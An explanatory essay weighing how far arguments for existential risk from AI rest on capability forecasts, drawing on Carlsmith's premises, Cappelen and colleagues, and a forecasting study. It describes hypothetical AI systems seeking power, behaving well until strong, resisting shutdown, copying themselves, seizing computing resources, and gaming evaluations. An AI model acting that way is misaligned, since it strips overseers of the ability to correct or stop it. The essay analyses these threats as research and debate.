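# Existential risk from AI: how far the arguments depend on capability forecasts, and what past forecasts show

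## The claim and the dispute over missed forecasts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical essay in Prospect, points back to earlier warnings by Stephen Hawking and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some prominent computer scientists now share the worry. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years, but that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate".

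The argument for existential risk from AI is roughly that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and that human ability is not an upper limit. Engineers train these systems without specifying their goals, and can't inspect a trained system to learn its plans. A system may therefore pursue goals its makers never intended, and if it is also much more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarize this argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes the book's case, along with Bengio's and Hinton's.

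No step of that argument contains a date, but the people who make it often give dates. In August 2025, two White House officials said that events had proved them wrong.

### The exchange between Sacks, Krishnan and Russell

OpenAI released its model GPT-5 that month after heavy promotion. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it felt like a PhD-level expert in every topic. Many people expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do. What they got was a string of bugs, and OpenAI abruptly cut off access to its older models before reversing itself. GPT-5 did reach state-of-the-art benchmark scores, but in daily use many people felt they had gone backwards. The journalist Garrison Lovely told this story in MIT Technology Review in December 2025, and posted the opening on his own site, Obsolete,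 as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. ("Doomers" is the mocking name for people who think AI may destroy humanity. Most of them would rather be known as advocates of AI safety.)

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post. Sacks was disputing the "rapid take-off" story, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes godlike. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models clustered around similar scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising in coding, maths or personality instead of one becoming all-knowing. He added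 that AI systems still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check the output.

These observations are good evidence that no take-off was under way in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one will come later. If recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further) starts only once AI can do most of the work of AI research, rival companies would bunch together and leapfrog each other until then, as Sacks saw them doing. Sacks acknowledged that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change".

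In his post, Sacks also gave a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects many models of similar ability to produce a balance of power in which no single AGI dominates. This argument assumes that each model stays under the control of the people who run it, which the other side doubts.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, made a blunter claim, this one about dates. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

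How soon is imminent? The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, granted Krishnan a reasonable point if the word meant the next six months or perhaps a year. But people mostly use it for years as opposed to decades, he argued, and on that reading one disappointing model from one company can't settle the matter. GPT-5 was a small step up from OpenAI's own o3 and a very large one from the original GPT-4, which put it on trend. Mowshowitz noted that even Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry who had just written in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, puts AGI something like 8 to 15 years away. (Marcus has his own quarrel with the forecasters. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that people who shouted that AGI was near sped up the very race they wanted to slow.)

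Mowshowitz also imagined someone warning in 1906 that the risk of a war between the great powers was growing, and an acquaintance telling him in 1911 that his fever dream must be fading because no war had come. The comparison fairly illustrates the mistake Mowshowitz has in mind, but he chose it knowing that war broke out in 1914. A sceptic could as easily choose a warning of a war that never came.

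Stuart Russell's answer appeared in December, when Lovely reported on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Some were eager to correct the impression that their case depended on AGI arriving very soon. It "isn't about imminence", said Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on controlling AI. Most of the interviewees said that their own expected dates had moved slightly later over the past year. They were glad of the extra time but thought the danger was as great as before. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, many people should be working on it.

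A reply like Russell's invites some suspicion, because someone who says after a disappointing year that the forecast was never essential may be right or may be saving face. Some of the best-known warnings did carry dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was among Lovely's interviewees, has a date in its title. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reads both that scenario and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. That is a doubtful reading of the book, whose title starts with "if". Still, if a scholar who set out to assess the claim thinks it includes a deadline, much of the public will too.

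The test is whether the argument still works without a date. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to state it that way. He wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed human intelligence. He said his argument required nothing more complicated. "At some point" is still a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and without a deadline it can't be shown to be wrong, which is partly a weakness. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected for reasons unrelated to timing. He thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

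By November 2026 the forecasts had shifted towards early dates again. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Mother Jones described the mood among those who fear an AI takeover as the most urgent yet and many of their premises as hotly contested. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google fell far short of such forecasts.

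Sacks, who had left his White House post in May 2026, had by then turned to arguments that do not depend on when AGI arrives. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic", that the risks were manageable, and that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for people who could.

### What the terms mean

Much of the confusion in this exchange comes from the vocabulary, especially the term *AGI*. Lovely describes it as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. Marcus, in the New York Times, defined it as AI as smart and flexible as any human expert. Early in 2025 Altman was eager to say that AGI was near, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). The plain sense, AI able to do roughly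 all the intellectual work that people can do, is good enough for most purposes, but people can still disagree about whether a given system fulfills a forecast of AGI.

*Superintelligence* is a step further and means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its definition also varies. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, announced in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, explained the word as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. CBS News sets a much stricter standard for breadth, describing a stage at which AI could outperform humans at every cognitive task.

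*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system actually pursues and what the people responsible for it want. The word also refers to research that tries to achieve that match. A very capable system can still be misaligned. Mother Jones mentions a tendency of frontier models to prioritize scoring well on evaluations over what their designers wanted, and its prominent example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such a model is already skilled but has applied its skill to the wrong end, so improving its capabilities would not by itself fix the problem.

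A *capability forecast* is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A *timeline* is a person's spread of probability over the dates at which some stated level of AI might arrive. People often confuse the two, which leads them to misjudge missed forecasts. Before the November update, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. If 2029 began without one, that would count somewhat against his estimate, and more heavily against an estimate of 95%. It would not refute him, because he had put the other half of his probability on later dates or on never.

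A *structural argument* is based on general features of goals, incentives and control and includes no date. The argument above about trained systems and unintended aims is an example. People seldom make purely structural arguments. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, considers three popular views (that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will transform the world shortly after) and observes that each combines a claim about AI's direction with a claim about speed and scale. Someone can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed. A dated forecast tests both at once, so a miss does not show which was wrong.

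The last term is *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Hinton's 10% is unconditional. It is the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Leaving aside other ways for AI to kill everyone, the unconditional probability is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of causing extinction in that period if it arrives, gets 10%. A second person who thinks arrival is only 10% likely, but extinction then certain, also gets 10%. If AI progress now stalls, both should lower their ten-year figure, but the stall alone gives the second person no reason to stop believing that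 superintelligence is fatal whenever it comes.

### How evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule says how far a belief should shift when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

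The vertical bar means "given" and ¬*H* means "*H* is false". The posterior odds (after the evidence) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio falls below one, the more the evidence counts against the hypothesis.

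A woman is waiting for a bus on a day when there may be a strike. She thinks it 80% likely that the buses are running, which is odds of 4 to 1. They normally come every 20 minutes, and she arrived at a random time. After ten minutes, no bus has come. A wait that long has a probability of 1/2 if the buses are running and is certain if there is a strike. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so her odds should fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the buses normally came once an hour, the same wait would have a probability of 5/6 without a strike, and her estimate should fall only to about 77%. If the 20-minute buses always ran exactly on time, she could be sure of the strike after waiting the full 20 minutes.

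She waits ten minutes on either route, but how much she learns from the wait depends on how strongly her hypothesis implied that a bus would have come by then.

In these terms, Krishnan's "proven wrong" implies a likelihood ratio close to zero. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026 that "Past predictive failures are not what is important", which, taken literally, implies a ratio of one. Neither man worked out a figure, and they were discussing different hypotheses. A quiet year can be strong evidence against the claim that "AGI will arrive within two years" but almost no evidence against the claim that "superintelligence, if anyone builds it, will escape human control".

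Does the claim of existential risk depend on the forecasts, and if so, at which steps of the argument? If the forecasts turn out to have a poor record, how much more likely was that record if the claim is false than if it is true?

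## Where capability forecasts enter the argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument as six premises about the years up to 2070, which makes it easier to see which steps need a forecast. It also gives each premise a probability. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

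The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. The definition requires neither superintelligence nor AGI, and Carlsmith admits that some systems that meet it might not threaten anyone.

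| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
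| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Only the first premise is openly a capability forecast. The other five multiply to

$$0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.079,$$

so on Carlsmith's figures the risk is about 8% if APS systems become feasible by 2070. A reader who gives that only a 30% chance should put the overall risk at about 2.4%, and a reader who gives it 95% should say about 7.5%. (The real spread would be a little wider. Someone at 95% probably expects APS systems early, which leaves more years before 2070 for everything else to go wrong.)

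So the forecast can weaken the argument much more than it can strengthen it. Certainty that APS systems are coming would raise Carlsmith's estimate only from 5% to 8%, because he already thought them likely, while certainty that they are not coming would reduce it to zero. But only near-certainty would bring the estimate close to zero. Carlsmith thinks that a probability below 10% for the first premise would be "weirdly confident", and even 10% leaves a risk of 0.8%.

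Carlsmith spends little time explaining where the 65% comes from. He cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which gave a probability of more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070, and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date for the first AGI was then 2038. He also cites a survey of AI experts. The experts gave a median probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the form of the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%. Using 3% for Carlsmith's first premise would lower his total to 0.24%, while using 50% would make it 4%. Both milestones are more demanding than APS systems, so neither figure fits the premise exactly, but the difference shows how much expert forecasts can change with the wording of the question.

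In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If faster AI progress affects only the first premise, it can't fully explain the increase, because even a probability of 100% for that premise gives an overall estimate of only 8%. In that case he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

The later steps also contain forecasts about what kind of AI people will build and how capable it will become. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful, and that collections of specialised systems will perform most tasks instead. Sacks's observation that models were specialising is more relevant to this premise than to the first.

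The fifth premise depends on how far AI goes beyond human ability. An AI system that outperforms any individual scientist may still be weaker than all the world's institutions using the best available technology, including other AI. Carlsmith points out that becoming more capable can take computing power, data, and trial and error in the physical world, some of which can't be hurried. Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies most strongly to this premise, and it is a reason to lower the 40% estimate however soon APS systems arrive.

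Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the total. When he put low and high estimates into every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. A longer list of premises may also produce a lower total, because people may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true, or may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He still got about 5% with a three-premise version, but this is a weak check because he had made his figures consistent across the versions.

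### Whether anyone ever builds it

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see it. He says the main arguments don't require APS systems to arrive in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates his premises in a looser form, replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future" and lists timelines as a precondition of the argument. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what happens over a few thousand years.

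The argument needs only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues then list four ways people might survive and treat them as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

- In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and nobody works out how to build AI powerful enough to be a threat.
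- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research.
- Under *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- Under *oversight*, some of that AI does have such goals, and people reliably detect it and switch it off.

The capability premise fails in the two plateau stories. In the other two, AI becomes as powerful as forecast and people survive anyway.

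Cappelen and colleagues work out the chance of destruction for several imaginary people who have different hopes for each layer. Multiplying the failures of the two plateaus together, and then the failures of alignment and oversight, shows how much of each result is due to the capability premise:

| Imaginary person | Chance that extremely powerful AI ever appears | Chance of destruction if it does | Overall |
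|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

(The paper remarks that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is in fact the ratio of their chances of destruction. For survival the ratio is only about three.)

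The moderate optimist thinks there is a 75% chance that dangerously powerful AI will never exist, even over thousands of years, and still estimates the overall danger at 6%. Cappelen and colleagues give another example. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, keeping the overall danger below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining cases. These are illustrations with unmeasured inputs, but they show that doubt about AI progress must be very strong to justify a low estimate by itself.

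One argument for a technical plateau, similar to Pinker's, is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the danger may not need superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, could be enough. Other arguments for a plateau are that language models will never learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that companies will run out of human text to train them on. These are reasons to expect slower progress over the next few decades, but they give very little reason to expect a plateau lasting a thousand years, because people may find other methods in that time.

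A cultural plateau, in which a worldwide ban keeps powerful AI from ever being built, is an odd thing for a sceptic to count on. The ban would have to overcome rivalry among companies and governments that all stand to gain from better AI, and Cappelen and colleagues expect it only if the people in charge become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous. Forecasts of powerful AI would then be wrong, but the claim about what such AI would have done might still be true.

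Srinivasan's hope of a balance of power between many AI models doesn't fit any of the four layers well. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed to count it as a fifth layer, in which aligned AI systems hold back misaligned ones. This layer doesn't depend on slow progress any more than alignment does. The philosopher Leonard Dung had raised the case to show that their method overstates the danger, because it leaves out any way of surviving they didn't list. They accepted that their figure is an upper bound, but doubted that the missing cases add much to the chance of survival. Carlsmith, by contrast, calls his total a lower bound, because disaster could also come in ways that his six premises don't cover.

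### When it arrives

Over thousands of years the arrival date may seem not to matter. Whether it does depends on one thing, the chance of catastrophe given arrival in a particular year. Adding up over the years *t* in which such AI might first arrive:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_t P(\text{arrival in } t) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{arrival in } t)$$

If the last term is the same for every year, it comes out of the sum, and the eventual risk is that number times the chance that AI ever arrives. A later arrival would then delay the danger without reducing it. But suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives in 2030 and 10% if it arrives in 2060, because people have used the extra 30 years well. (These figures are invented, and only the direction matters.) Someone who is sure that AI will arrive, and thinks the two dates equally likely, would put the risk at 15%. Ruling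 out 2030 lowers that estimate to 10%. If later arrival is safer in this way, a missed early forecast lowers the estimated risk even for someone who is certain that AI will arrive.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to think the chance of catastrophe is likely to fall with time. Fifty years is a long time for alignment research. He also expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems are caught lying to people or breaking out of a test environment. The more years there are between the first of these and the arrival of highly capable systems, the more people can learn from them. But he also points to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Cappelen and colleagues add that the more deeply people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder it becomes to turn back. Extra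 years therefore help if people use them to work on the problem. Whether an arrival date 30 years off is a reason to relax depends on a separate estimate of how many years that work needs. Toner thought such a date was not a reason to relax.

A deadline in the question can make this harder to see. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers the risk by 2070, and he notes that a later date would raise it. If APS systems were going to arrive in 2080 instead of 2050, his estimate for 2070 should fall sharply, although people in 2080 might be no safer. Comparing two published estimates of the risk therefore requires checking their end dates first.

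### By what route

The early version of the argument depended on AI arriving suddenly. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*: it treated alignment as the source of the danger, assumed that superintelligence would probably come through a sudden jump in capability, and concluded that existential catastrophe was a likely result. The jump was the reason to think that one AI system could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. It was also the reason to think that engineers could not solve alignment by trial and error, since they might not get another chance after their first serious failure. And it made plausible what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops behaving well once it is strong.

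By 2019 some of the best-known researchers no longer based their arguments on a sudden jump in AI capability. In Adamczewski's account, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still saw alignment as the problem but argued that it could be serious even if progress was gradual. If companies used misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values might slowly lose their influence over the future. Other people had turned to dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse or a greater chance of war between the great powers. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one. The dangers unrelated to alignment also seldom reached existential scale. The newer arguments therefore depended less on capability forecasts, but some of them supported only weaker claims about existential risk.

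Some arguments that moved away from assuming sudden progress still partly relied on it. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that an AI arms race makes most sense if the racers expect a sudden gain that rewards whoever reaches it first.

Carlsmith has seen some of this drift in other people, but says his own reasons for concern have stayed much the same. He separates five ideas that people tend to conflate as "take-off". Progress might be *fast*. It might be *discontinuous*, much faster than past trends would have predicted. It might be *concentrated*, with one group or AI system ending up far more powerful than anybody else. There might be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI helps to build better AI and growth becomes explosive for a time. Or a single system might repeatedly improve itself, which is Carlsmith's narrower sense of *recursive self-improvement*. Any of these could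 happen without some of the others, and he assumes none of them.

The close race between companies that Sacks described in 2025 counts against concentrated take-off. It is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, because he worries that humans will lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. He observes that no single person rules the world, yet chimpanzees still have no say in it. A gradual and evenly matched race should lower his estimate somewhat, since it would leave more time to notice and correct failures, but it would not remove any of his premises.

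If a conclusion still follows after this kind of retreat from a doubtful assumption, the case for it is stronger than it looked. But if people keep the conclusion and look for new premises, there is reason to wonder whether the original premises were ever why they believed it. It therefore matters whether particular people changed their arguments or different people had different arguments all along. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference that year, gives some support to the second possibility. Its author had thought that everyone held versions of one idea, but came away with at least six distinct arguments, each of which a person could believe without the others. This is awkward for critics such as the AI start-up Mechanize, which complains in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that there is "no standard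 argument to respond to".

The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* again relies on sudden progress. It argues for preparing now for new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and much else, on the expectation that an intelligence explosion would bring them in quick succession. If AI progress turns out to be slow, that argument loses much of its urgency, more than Carlsmith's does.

The arguments also depend on whether advanced AI will come from today's methods. Carlsmith's third premise rests partly on those methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is explicitly about them. If researchers reached superintelligence by another method that let them choose and check its goals, a large part of both arguments would no longer apply. The sooner advanced AI arrives, the more useful today's evidence is, because AI that arrives in three years will probably resemble the AI people can study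 now.

Every version of the argument that ends in existential catastrophe assumes that somebody builds very powerful AI. This is true even of the version in *ASI existential risk* by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), which does not depend on AI escaping human control. He thinks the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would give great power to whoever uses it and make dangerous technologies easier to create. Perfect alignment would not address that danger, but a plateau in AI capabilities would.

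### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the path events take will hardly affect the outcome. They class the date superintelligence will arrive and the exact way it would defeat us as hard calls, but they consider it an easy call that everyone will die if anyone builds it with present methods. In a passage Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they compare this to physics, where physicists often can't calculate which path a system will take, "but we know where almost all paths lead".

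This is partly right, because an outcome can be predictable even when its path or timing is not. Anyone can predict that perfume from an open bottle will scent a whole closed room, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, a doctor may be right about a patient's disease but badly wrong about how many months the patient has left.

It is easy to predict that the perfume will spread because there are enormously more ways for its molecules to be spread around the room than bunched in a corner, and physicists have good reason to treat each arrangement as about equally likely. They have also watched gases spread many times. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and nobody has watched a superintelligence being built. Perhaps most of the goals an AI system could have would lead it to get rid of us, but we can conclude little from that until we know how training selects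 among those goals, and it does not select at random. Cappelen and colleagues agree that it doesn't, but they are still worried because they expect companies to train AI workers to beat their competitors.

Without a count, intelligent people can't agree on which outcome is improbable. Carlsmith says that his disaster scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future of that type are generally wrong. Many people who are more worried than he is think survival is the specific outcome, because it requires a long list of other things to go right. If APS systems become feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's remaining four premises give a risk of roughly 10%. Those two conditions are about as close as his premises come to "if anyone builds it". He has since become more pessimistic, and APS systems can be far weaker than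 superintelligence. Still, he looked at much the same considerations and did not find the outcome easy to predict.

Quirk likes the distinction as an introduction to the subject, but also objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Some of the paths depend on decisions that people have yet to make. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". That is a forecast about laboratories, governments and voters. Unlike molecules, people can read such a forecast and act differently because of it.

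The easy call, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", is conditional. It gives a reason to act this decade only if somebody may well build superintelligence fairly soon. *The Problem*, an online statement of a similar case, supplies this missing premise at the start by claiming that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that systems as general as humans will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. The first claim is hard to deny, since computers already play chess better than any human. The second is a forecast about speed, which is a hard call by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard.

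### How much the two sides disagree about capabilities

If capability forecasts were the main reason worried people and sceptics disagree, the two groups should give very different answers about what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a follow-up to its summer 2022 tournament, in which it reports that subject experts and general forecasters disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the follow-up brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out why they disagreed.

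Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the other two were subject experts. The worried participants were all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

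Neither group changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their figures gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarize the other's arguments well.

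Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best they found would close the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in theory but said that they would respond to a demonstration. By contrast, progress in many ordinary AI capabilities, and AI's effects on the economy in the near term, did not make strong cruxes. Yet these are what people usually argue about when a forecast fails. (An average can hide a great deal. A result that both sides thought very unlikely might move them much further.)

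The most telling result is that worried participants and sceptics gave similar answers on the first premise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median answer was 88% among worried participants and 90% among sceptics. The sceptics' low risk estimate of 0.12% therefore did not come from doubting that powerful AI would arrive this century. Some of them did doubt that it would be enough to cause severe harm, because AI might also need strong physical abilities, or because a long tail of tasks might still need people.

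The two groups disagreed about the timing of a later stage, when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were not far apart. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters that included extinction, a collapse in population and very low human well-being. So a good part of the disagreement about 2100 is about how fast the world would change once it contained powerful AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents.

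The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its medians can't represent experts or forecasters in general. Carlsmith similarly admits that the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with are heavily selected for worrying about it. But the study can show that intelligent people can agree about whether powerful AI will come this century and still differ by a factor of more than 150 about the danger. Besides the speed of change, the participants disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

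## Reasons for expecting loss of control, and what they assume

The four main theoretical arguments for expecting loss of control predate modern language models. An AI system can be very intelligent whatever its goals are (orthogonality). Most goals give a system reasons to keep running and to gain resources (instrumental convergence). People find it hard to specify everything they want in a form a machine can follow. And AI that designs better AI might set off an intelligence explosion. Each argument assumes something about what AI will be able to do.

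### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined orthogonality as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island.

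Bostrom argues that a mind clever enough to outwit us might not be wise enough to treat us well, contrary to what many people hope. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

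Orthogonality means only that a superintelligence could have any goal. We can infer very little from this about the goals of the one a particular company builds. So the thesis removes a reason to be confident of safety, but we can't use it to estimate the probability of disaster.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that people could lose control of AI assumes general intelligence, the kind that lets humans deal with almost any problem. The orthogonality premise is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to a given end, because an AI with general intelligence could also ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, and might then abandon them. If the two premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow.

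One reply is that an agent can think about a goal without giving it up. A chess champion may know that chess is only a game and still care about winning. Bostrom had also argued that a system could fail many tests of full rationality and still be very powerful. I think this answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but its defenders still have to show that skill at finding means to ends is enough, without the rest of general intelligence, to take control from people. Pinker's doubts apply to this claim about capability.

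Bostrom also claimed that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This was a natural view when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand, but it is doubtful now. As *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out, companies start by training a system on a vast amount of human writing, so it needs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This already makes it much less alien than a sand-counter, though it might understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

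### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that even a harmless goal could be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that people will need to design intelligent systems carefully to prevent harmful behavior. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from the year before, is a robot that cares only about playing chess. Even without malice or a fear of death, it will try to stop people from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess, and it will try to break into other machines and steal resources, because more computing power would help it play.

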